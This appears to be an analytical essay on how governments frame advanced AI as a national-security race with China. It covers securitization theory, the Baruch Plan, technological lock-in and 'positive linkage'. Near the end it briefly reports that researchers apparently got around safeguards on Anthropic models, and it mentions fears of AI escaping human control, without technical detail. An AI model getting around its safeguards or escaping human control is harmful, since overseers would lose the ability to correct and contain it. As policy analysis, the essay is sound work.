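The Commission's report mentions China 696 times. Biden's order is mostly about risk, and it required developers of the largest models to report their training and test results to the government. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the drug and aviation industries have long been subject to similar rules, so governments can introduce them for AI without securitizing it.

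Some of this contrast is probably due to the type of document. A commission on national security will discuss armies, and an executive order mostly tells agencies what to do. A 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, scored 43.7% on militarization, four times the Commission's score. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see this as an even stronger emphasis on rivalry. But the report is an overview of AI and national security, so the score may just reflect descriptions of military technology.

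They also consider whether the party in power explains the difference, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call the evidence inconclusive. Biden's officials worried about China in private, which a researcher who read only the executive order would miss. Transformer cites Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's top officials came back to China.

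Most of the scientists' texts treat humanity, not the nation, as the thing to protect. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as a threat-based macrosecuritization because it names an existential threat to humanity, calls for urgent action and compares AI with dangers that have led to exceptional measures. They classify the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety as risk-based because those try to fit AI into ordinary governance.

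These labels are debatable, and another reader could easily have swapped them. The extinction statement names no enemy and proposes no measure, and "mitigating" a risk is the language of risk management. The scientists' Beijing statement proposes that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval, a much more drastic demand.

Aschenbrenner's essay is one of the exceptions among the experts' texts. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as national and threat-based, with the United States representing a "free world" that must be protected from China. They see a similar outlook in Project 2025, a policy agenda compiled by conservative think tanks.

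A collection of 25 hand-picked texts can show that both ways of talking exist, but not how common either is. The government documents came from a search for AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so documents that treat AI as ordinary business were unlikely to be included. Only two of the 25 texts treat it that way. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not report checking whether a second person would code the passages the same way. Their newest texts are from 2024, before Trump returned to office.

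### What word counts can show

Futerman used a simpler method on Aschenbrenner's essay, counting 31 mentions of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of the 7 uses of "existential", 3 were about an "existential race" with China, and only 1 was clearly about the danger AGI poses to humanity.

The first comparison is weaker than it looks because "national security" is a stock phrase with no close synonym, while a writer who fears for humanity can also write about catastrophe or loss of control. Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter to aligning superintelligence, and a count of "humanity" would miss most of it. The uses of "existential" are better evidence because they show what he thinks is at stake. But there are only seven, and Futerman, who strongly opposes the essay, decided which were clear.

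Both analyses put the essay on the national side, which seems right. They are not fully independent, since Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells thank Futerman for his comments on their article. Neither can show whether the essay persuaded anyone.

### Who promotes the race, and what they gain

Rendall and colleagues write that a narrative of a race already under way has taken hold in the United States. One of their sources is *When the chips are down* (April 2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim on how technology companies have used this narrative. Liu's article for Transformer is largely based on the paper.

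Companies that sell AI to the armed forces have an obvious interest in the race. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive says that either America or its adversaries will own AI, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Wang wants America to win the race, but he also advised against a government AGI project modeled on the Manhattan Project.

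Other companies have used China as an argument against regulation. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plans, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

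OpenAI had tried something similar much earlier. According to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch.

Companies also use the rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". An official who listens to both will hear them disagree about how to beat China, but won't hear either question that aim.

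Not everyone who promoted the race argument stood to profit from it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. Liu counts both among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's belief that AGI might arrive soon and give the winner lasting dominance. People worried about AI catastrophe therefore helped bring the race argument into government. (The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as Liu discloses.)

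Some evidence suggests that members of Congress and other policymakers find the argument persuasive. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of congressional hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, identifies a theme it calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies do necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. One speaker at the hearings warned against copying China's regulations. China can thus be both the rival America has to beat and an example of excessive state control.

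The online magazine Responsible Statecraft describes a man who finds that policymakers in favour of regulating AI change their position when he brings up China. Hashim told the magazine that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot because it works. China analyst Samm Sacks calls it an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done. These anecdotes come from people who mostly dislike the race narrative, but lobbyists are paid to know what persuades politicians, and they keep bringing up China.

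The White House has adopted the argument openly. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that hostile foreign powers were turning AI into a weapon. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats his speech as a clear statement of the security view. Trump's version, from September 2026, was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Beijing's own security claims

Like American politicians, China's central government has securitized AI. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng finds in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. The leadership can act without their permission but needs their effort, so it addresses its public claims to a much wider audience than the small circle of party leaders who make the decisions.

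The American race argument is mainly about a foreign rival, but Chinese leaders also worry about the survival of their own regime. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes how the chatbot's success made them fear both losing ground to the United States and losing control of ideas at home. They responded by regulating generative AI while developing their own. The later success of the Chinese lab DeepSeek then alarmed the Americans.

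This sequence fits the spiral that critics of racing fear, although it began with a commercial product rather than a speech. But Chinese security talk does not necessarily express a wish to dominate. In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Zeng (2025) found considerable admiration for American leadership in AI and more interest in catching up than in overtaking. Zeng's 2021 article also warned that securitization could turn China inward and damage its AI industry, so Beijing may have its own reasons to limit securitization.

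### What Washington has done

The best evidence that American leaders have accepted that AI is an existential contest would be a costly or unusual measure, though securitization theory does not require one.

The Biden administration's October 2022 chip export controls are a good candidate for securitization. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls them sweeping, unilateral and extraterritorial, meaning they also applied to business outside the United States. It describes how official concern had shifted from the misuse of advanced AI in general to China in particular. The controls were exceptional in their reach, and they put security ahead of the profits of some of America's most valuable companies. But the controls did not suspend normal politics, because the government used its ordinary power to license exports.

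Trump kept the idea of a race but drew different conclusions from it. On his first day back in office he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. His AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, set out to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, discourage state laws on AI and buy more AI for the government, especially the armed forces. These are all ordinary government measures. Governments usually invoke security to justify doing things they otherwise couldn't, but here it has mostly been used to justify leaving companies alone.

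But *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the federal government asserting influence over every layer of the AI industry in the name of the race, which makes American policy more like China's. The two trends are compatible, since a government can care a great deal about where companies sell chips without caring much about how they test models.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research with AI. The executive order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the order set up a science programme with ordinary public funding rather than a crash effort to build AGI before China.

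The strongest evidence against full acceptance is the decision to let Nvidia sell China better chips. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and that the American government would take a quarter of the proceeds. A government would be unlikely to allow this if it expected whichever country reached AGI first to dominate the other. Taking a share of the proceeds also trades security against money, which securitization is supposed to rule out.

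David Sacks, then Trump's main adviser on AI, answered this objection by arguing that it is better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to push China into making its own, and that America wins if the world runs on its technology. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) likewise treats the H200 authorisation as a display of American power. This strategy is coherent, but it suits a contest over market share, which the loser would survive. Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy publication, argued in October that the old consensus putting national security before chip sales was already breaking down, partly because American technology companies wanted foreign customers.

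Liu reports that several of Trump's officials did not believe AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". These officials had accepted that there was a race, but not that AGI was imminent, which is the premise that makes the race existential.

The most exceptional act of the period was Hegseth's decision to label Anthropic, an American company, a supply chain risk. This comes close to what securitization theorists warn about. But the dispute was about how the armed forces could use an existing model, not about reaching AGI first, and the courts could review the decision.

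### A voluntary accord

In 2026 the administration began to pay more attention to the dangers of the models themselves. An executive order in June asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models for national security risks before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes this as a major change of position. Williams (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order*, makes clear that the process is voluntary. A draft order to create a self-regulatory body for leading developers stalled inside the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

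By September, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, companies that had done much to spread the race narrative, supported a coordinated slowdown for the sake of safety. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that Trump refused mainly because he saw AI as a contest with China, and that his allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, noted that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that even Xi Jinping took a different view.

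Wæver warned that people who raise an alarm do not control the response. In this case, awkwardly for the companies, a president turned down their new request using an argument they had made themselves. He may have had other reasons too, such as the economic benefits of the AI boom, but the companies could not easily reject the race as a reason.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and still supported building data centres quickly despite local opposition.

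Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the Accord creates no legally binding rules. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Independent audits could help show whether the companies keep their word, but the Accord is still the opposite of an emergency measure. The government would not have relied on voluntary commitments if it had accepted that superintelligence threatened human survival. Had it fully accepted the race argument, it might have merged the companies or made their research secret. The idea that America must beat China has become very hard to oppose in Washington, but it has not yet led to the government powers that an AGI Manhattan Project would need.

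### What the public accepts

Americans seem to favour AI safety over speed. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in April and May 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Nine per cent preferred that it develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules.

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn and got a similar result. Sixty-four per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence, so its poll deserves more caution than Gallup's, but both found very little support for developing AI quickly whatever the risks.

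Neither result shows that the public rejects the race argument. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, which is popular for its own sake, and did not mention that China might get ahead if America slowed down. A respondent could easily choose safety and still want the United States to stay ahead. A better test would be a survey experiment in which half the respondents, chosen at random, first read that China would gain from an American slowdown. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the race framing changes people's minds.

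Public caution has had little effect on the politicians who would have to approve either a crash programme or a slowdown. In September 2026 some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Garekar, writing the same month, thought major safety legislation was unlikely until something went badly wrong.

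## Why do security framings crowd out other policies?

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why states so often fail to act against dangers that could destroy all of them. In his view, leaders face two rival security claims, one about humanity and one about the nation. When the national claim prevails, leaders put their own state's power ahead of measures that would protect everyone. Critics of racing, above all Gideon Futerman, have used this explanation to argue that treating AGI as a national security issue will crowd out safety policies.

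### Ten dangers to humanity

Sears's dissertation, which he defended in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023), is about what he called macrosecuritization failure. This happens when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers a way to survive it, but states do too little to reduce the danger.

In a summary reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears argues that no world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. They can agree only if their leaders fear the shared danger more than they fear one another. Sears names three conditions that affect which fear is stronger: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threats.

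The table lists his ten cases. The last column is a rough estimate, not part of his analysis, of how much the great powers would have had to give up to heed the warnings.

| Case | Outcome | Cost to the great powers |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | High: giving up the bomb, or the chance to build one |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Success | Low: other states did most of the giving up |
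| Biological weapons | Success | Low for states that had nuclear weapons |
| Ozone hole | Success | Low: industry could develop substitutes |
| Nuclear winter | Success | Moderate: fewer weapons, but each side kept a deterrent |
| Global warming | Failure | High: replacing fossil fuels |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | High: giving up deterrence |
| Artificial intelligence | Failure | High, if AI brings military and economic power |
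| Climate emergency | Failure | High: replacing fossil fuels quickly |
| Loss of biodiversity | Failure | High: changing how people farm, fish and build |

The successes are partial, and how the cases are sorted is open to dispute. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, asks whether the biological weapons treaty should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated so extensively. The list also omits the superpowers' limits on missile defences, which he considers an excellent example of cooperation. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that policymakers tend to "eternalize" dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change.

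### The plan to share control of the atom

Sears studied three cases in detail, and the international control of atomic energy is the closest to the debate about AGI. In January 1946 the American secretary of state appointed five men, led by his deputy Dean Acheson, to study how the world could control the new technology. A group of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, did most of the work. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was the group's leading scientist.

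The obvious solution, banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check, would still have let each country mine uranium and run plants for peaceful purposes. A country could have turned these to making bombs, so inspectors would have had to guess what a government meant to do with a legal plant.

The US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The covering letter called the plan "a place to begin". The Authority would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving only safer work to individual countries. Inspectors could then treat any secret national mine or plant as a violation, whatever its purpose. If a government seized one of the Authority's plants, everyone would know, and other countries would have time to respond.

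President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority but added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. In the version he presented on 14 June, the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban and destroy all atomic weapons, then discuss controls, and the veto would remain. The United States tested another bomb in the Pacific on 1 July, during the talks. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

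Each government had a reason to insist on its own order of steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with nothing in place to stop a secret Soviet project.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this history that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. That is encouraging for people who want a similar scheme for AI, since a claim about humanity's survival became the basis of official policy in the world's most powerful country within a year of Hiroshima. But the scheme also needed Soviet agreement, and Stalin, who had made the bomb an urgent priority, seems never to have considered international control. A different debate in Washington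 would probably not have changed his mind.

Like the Baruch Plan, which Stalin refused, Aschenbrenner's proposed deal would require a rival, in this case China, to give up its own project in return for a share of the peaceful benefits. Aschenbrenner could reply that China would be unable to refuse, because superintelligence would be decisive in a way that a handful of atomic bombs was not. But the prospect of such a decisive advantage would also give China a stronger reason to act before the offer came.

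Efforts to address the ozone hole went better. British scientists reported the hole in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases destroying the ozone layer. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined despite the Cold War. Scientists had persuaded governments that everyone was in danger, but no country could gain a military lead by making more of these gases. The two cases therefore differ in what states stood to lose as well as in how people described the danger.

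### Cause or correlation?

The same problem affects the whole list. In all six failures, the great powers would have had to make large military or economic sacrifices, while in at least three of the four successes they gave up little. The size of the sacrifice therefore predicts the results about as well as the framing does. It may also explain the framing, since leaders who don't want to give something up have a motive to talk about national survival.

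Three of the failures concern climate and biodiversity, where national security is not the most obvious cause. Futerman himself mentions the "merchants of doubt", well-funded opponents who tried to make climate change seem less urgent and did not need to present another country as the greater threat to do so.

Futerman's wording also makes the link between national framing and danger look stronger than it is. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, he writes that national securitization is dangerous by definition if it leads to macrosecuritization failure. This is true because "failure" includes an inadequate response, but it doesn't establish that national securitization caused the inadequate response. He later agreed that he had worded this poorly.

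Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, offers an explanation based on incentives, which could hold even if no one chose the wrong narrative. While a technology is new, states are uncertain about it and differ widely in their ability to develop it, which makes cooperation difficult. Once it is mature, earlier arrangements limit what states can change. According to a summary published by the British International Studies Association, it will often be "either too early or too late" for a good agreement.

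Framing could still matter, too. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that the rival powers' strategic culture shaped how people talk about national security, and that this language provided an intellectual justification for deterrence and obscured the case for protecting humanity as a whole. Sears's theory also includes material conditions, such as the balance of power and the interests of domestic groups, so it depends less on framing than Futerman's summary suggests.

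The best evidence that framing shapes policy would be a government that changed how it saw a danger, and then changed its policy, while the weapons and the balance of power stayed much the same. Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet Union comes close. In the 1980s he began to speak of security as something the superpowers could only have together, and in 1987 he and President Reagan agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles. But the Soviet economy was also in trouble, which gave him other reasons to end the arms race.

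AI is a weak addition to the list of failures because Sears defended his dissertation a month before ChatGPT's release. Few leaders had given much thought to advanced AI by then, so it was very early to say they had failed to respond.

### How dangerous technology gets locked in

Matthew Rendall builds on Sears in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), where he asks why nuclear weapons still exist. He summarizes the argument in a forum post, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. He starts from the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, before people agree that it is dangerous. By the time they agree, institutions have formed around it and it is hard to get rid of. In 1946 Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb needed international control. Later leaders understood the danger better, but by then their defence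 policies depended on the bomb.

Rendall adds that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars less frequent while making the next one far worse. If deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year, a president who serves for four years faces a risk of about 4%, while the risk over a century is 63%. Each successive government may find the gamble acceptable until war comes. Most of the benefits go to people alive now, but much of the expected harm falls on other countries and later generations.

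Ordinary voters do not seem to make this calculation. Surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war has a sizable chance of killing them, yet few call it one of their country's biggest problems. A 1986 study found that people saw unemployment and inflation as current problems but nuclear war as a worry for the distant future. They also felt they could do nothing about nuclear war.

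Rendall thinks AI might follow the same path. Aligning a superintelligence may not end the danger, though many people hope it will. Alignment may be more like curing all disease than curing polio, and a solution might not last. He borrows an image from Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. Rendall and colleagues also worry that apparent success in aligning AGI could make governments complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have.

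This complicates one of Futerman's more hopeful arguments. He points out that the Baruch Plan failed partly because one side already had the bomb, whereas nobody has superintelligence yet, so countries might find it easier to give up. But because nobody has it, their leaders may not believe it is dangerous, or even possible. The best time for an agreement would be after leaders are convinced of the danger and before their countries depend on the technology, and that period could be short.

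Because of lock-in, a security framing can also have lasting effects even if people stop believing in it. An emergency might justify building data centres and giving AI a role in the armed forces. Afterwards, jobs, profits and military plans would be reasons to keep both.

### From national survival to fewer choices

Futerman's argument about AI can be set out as a chain:

1. The nation, rather than humanity, becomes the thing to protect.
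2. Supremacy over rivals becomes the measure of success.
3. Decisions move from public debate to security agencies.
4. Critics inside and outside the project lose access to the people who decide.
5. Pauses, joint projects and ordinary regulation come to look like concessions to the enemy.

The switch from protecting humanity to protecting the nation is easy to find in Aschenbrenner's essay and in much American political speech. It matters because the usual ways to protect a nation, such as military strength, are often poor ways to protect humanity. If an AI threatens everyone, a nation can't protect itself by getting that AI first. Futerman accepts that security framings may not crowd out other policies if leaders see AGI itself as the threat.

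The United States officially aims for supremacy in AI, but its decision to let Nvidia sell better chips to China shows that supremacy does not always mean reaching AGI first.

A security framing is less certain to move decisions to security agencies. In 1946 American scientists helped defeat a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy. Congress instead created a civilian commission, with Lilienthal as its first chairman. But the same law imposed strict secrecy and stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

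According to a legal paper's abstract in Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US* (2026), American policymakers now present misinformation, children's safety on social media and even antitrust as cybersecurity problems. These issues are important but not existential. Once policymakers frame them as security threats, officials can use laws and arguments meant for emergencies. The security framing of AI has not gone nearly that far, since private companies still make most decisions about advanced models.

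Critics may lose influence well before they lose access. Many of the scientists who had doubts about the wartime bomb were sidelined, but Oppenheimer later chaired the civilian Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers. In 1949 they advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but Truman went ahead a few months later. The government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954. A secret national project could shut out AI safety researchers just as firmly.

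There is better evidence that a race makes restraint look like a concession, since competition with China was Trump's main reason for refusing a coordinated slowdown. But he accepted an incident channel with Beijing and a voluntary safety accord at home. The framing therefore seems to block mainly the measures that would slow development, a narrower effect than Futerman describes. If safety requires more time, though, those measures matter most.

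Treating the internet as a security matter after the attacks of 11 September 2001 may have held back privacy regulation in the United States, as Charlie Harrison, who has written on the subject, suggests in a comment on *Against Aschenbrenner*. He also doubts that rhetoric alone mattered, and asks Futerman whether military and economic incentives might do as much as rhetoric to turn AGI into a security issue.

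Futerman fears that security framing would crowd out modest measures as well as ambitious ones. Technical standards, tests of dangerous abilities and companies' safety policies all came about through ordinary politics or private initiative, without an emergency. Aschenbrenner's Project would probably need one.

Futerman also suspected that AGI might be too expensive to build without a national emergency to justify the cost. If so, a pause would be easier than it looked, because governments would only have to decline to pay. This argument is weaker now, because private investors have since paid for data centres on a scale he thought might require the state. AGI may therefore arrive soon even if nobody securitizes it.

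### Can a government relax once it is ahead?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a long lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Futerman sees a paradox in this plan. To get the money and powers for the Project, its supporters must persuade Congress and the president that national survival depends on being first. To use the lead for safety, somebody must then undo that belief by persuading the same people that it is safe to slow down.

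An official who has spent three years telling Congress that a few months could decide the country's future would find it hard to support researchers' request for a six-month delay. The official would have to explain why those months no longer matter, and opponents could quote the earlier speeches. Intelligence about China's progress would be uncertain, so the lead could always turn out to be smaller than it seemed. The Manhattan Project and the missile gap both show how a security establishment can keep racing without a real competitor.

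The plan could still work despite the paradox. Officials who feared that their own system might escape could see a delay as protecting the country. Congress could also decide in advance which test results would stop the project, so that nobody had to win that argument once the results came in. But these safeguards require the government to treat loss of control, as well as China, as a national danger from the beginning.

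Governments have reversed security policies before. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years, starting in 1958. In 1972 the superpowers limited their missiles and missile defences. South Africa dismantled its six atomic bombs around 1990, as the conflicts on its borders were ending. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now.

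These cases show that securitization can be reversed, but they give someone with a two-year lead little reason to expect a reversal in time. The 1972 agreements came 23 years after the first Soviet atomic test, when the two sides were roughly equal. Other reversals came when the conflict was fading, and some reversals did not last. The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a study that Congress published in 1972, welcomed that year's limits as set "at least for a time", and the United States left the treaty on missile defences 30 years later.

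The Baruch Plan is probably the nearest precedent for what Aschenbrenner proposes, because the United States made the offer when it was the only country with the bomb. Its leaders were willing to give up their lead in exchange for safety, but only if they could keep it until the end of the process.

### Incentives or narratives?

In a July 2024 comment on Futerman's essay *Against Aschenbrenner*, Stephen Clare objected that the essay treats the choice between protecting the nation and protecting humanity as a choice of narrative and neglects incentives. He pointed out that Aschenbrenner considers a treaty but rejects it as unstable. If Aschenbrenner is right, even leaders who wanted to protect humanity would end up racing. Clare also thought that Aschenbrenner cared about national security largely as a way to safeguard humanity's future.

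Futerman admitted that he had missed the passage about a treaty, but replied that the argument that a treaty would be unstable depends on a particular view of how states behave. If states mainly want security, they may be able to reach a stable agreement, and Aschenbrenner's prediction that they can't may be partly self-fulfilling. Futerman also thought motives made little difference, because a race meant to save humanity would have the same effects as one meant to save America.

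He also conceded that his argument would not convince someone who was sure that cooperation is very difficult, that alignment is fairly easy, and that an American lead matters most. He considered these assumptions controversial and thought Aschenbrenner had done far too little to justify them.

Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was too dismissive of cooperation and that securitization often raises risks. But he said critics must show that securitization is more dangerous on balance than the alternative. Attempts at cooperation might fail, and they could also create dangers, such as spreading the technology to more countries or leading to a stable authoritarian regime.

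Both men may be right about different situations. In a prisoner's dilemma, changing the narrative would achieve nothing unless it also changed what each state wanted. In a trust dilemma, where doubt about the rival is the only reason to race, talk of a fight for national survival can push both states into a race neither wanted. Whether Futerman's argument works depends heavily on which dilemma the United States and China face, and Sears's cases can't show which it is.

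Clare's demand for a comparison is fair, but the historical record does not provide one. Sears's cases show that governments often put national power ahead of reducing common dangers, but not what would have happened if those governments had trusted each other and one had cheated. Futerman replies that a poor chance of cooperation does not make national securitization a good idea, since governments could still regulate AI through ordinary politics.

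Futerman's preferred alternative, securitizing AI on behalf of humanity, could also crowd out other policies. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that emergency measures for humanity's sake could erode normal politics, and that a dominant power could present its own interests as everyone's. They point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on dangerous technologies, where the same reasoning leads to global surveillance. An agency that could inspect every large data centre might prevent a catastrophe, but somebody would have to decide who ran it and what else its inspectors could look at. Futerman expects a humanity framing to close off fewer options than a national one, though he says the question needs much more discussion.

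## Can a security framing serve safety?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call it positive linkage when a state treats something as a threat to its own security and its response also makes others safer. For example, suppose the United States orders its AI companies to stop their models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The government may care only about Americans, but the order also protects other countries because a pandemic would not stop at the border. In negative linkage, states treat each other as the threat, and their efforts to protect themselves make it harder to protect humanity.

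Positive linkage is the best reason not to reject security language altogether. A national government, unlike any world body, already has the laws, agencies and money to act in an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore think national action may be a practical first step towards an international agreement. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, want the United States to improve AI safety both unilaterally and through cooperation.

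### Cases of positive linkage

To keep AI from helping with biological weapons, a government could require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and it could tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders. China loses nothing if American models don't help terrorists, so it has no reason to retaliate. Every government also wants to keep such weapons out of private hands. But the protection is incomplete, because a developer in another country could publish an equally capable model without the same limits. The first government therefore has a selfish reason to seek an agreement.

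Loss of control could unite governments in the same way. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries. Some experts on each side feared intelligence explosions and AI systems that escape human control, though their governments may not rank these dangers as highly.

Protecting model weights is a less obvious case, because the motive may be pure rivalry. The United States might order better security only to stop China from copying its models, but the same defences would keep out criminals and terrorists. Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safety training quickly and cheaply, so better security might make the world safer even though it would leave China worse off.

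A historical example is President Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons in November 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons and gained little from germs, which act slowly and are hard to control, but a poorer country might have used American research to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states gave up their programmes for reasons of national security before they negotiated the 1972 treaty. Britain had in fact proposed a treaty before Nixon's announcement, but his decision made one much easier to reach.

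They also conclude that the American decision lowered the absolute risk of biological attack. This is hard to establish, given the huge secret programme the Soviet Union built, partly because it suspected the Americans of cheating. A country that disarms for its own reasons still has to convince its rivals that it has disarmed.

Nixon also gave up a weapon that his armed forces could do without. Officials who expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power will not see AI as dispensable. They might if they became convinced that nobody could control it, since a weapon that may harm its owner is not worth much.

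### How the linkage turns negative

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that the effect of a security framing depends mainly on how it describes the threat and which measures follow, and less on whom it is supposed to protect. A government that fears an engineered pandemic can protect itself without frightening its rivals, but one that mainly fears China is likely to militarize AI, spend more on the race and take less care. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* adds that tying AI leadership to national security turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions about survival.

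This can affect allies too. In September 2026 the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them, on the grounds that the companies were American, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A dangerous flaw in those models would threaten both countries, and British testers might find one the Americans had missed.

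An emergency order that June combined safety concerns with nationality restrictions in a stranger way. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Within about a day, the Commerce Department notified Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern.

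If the flaw was dangerous, an American could have exploited it as easily as a foreigner. The order protected everyone only because Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down worldwide. Fable 5 returned to the public after 18 days.

### Could ordinary politics do the same work?

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman accepts that better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of model weights may be useful, but argues that governments could easily introduce them through ordinary politics. RAND has outlined several ways to strengthen security at AI companies without an emergency, including a government programme that authorises developers for federal use, an industry consortium that certifies its members, and self-regulation with government help.

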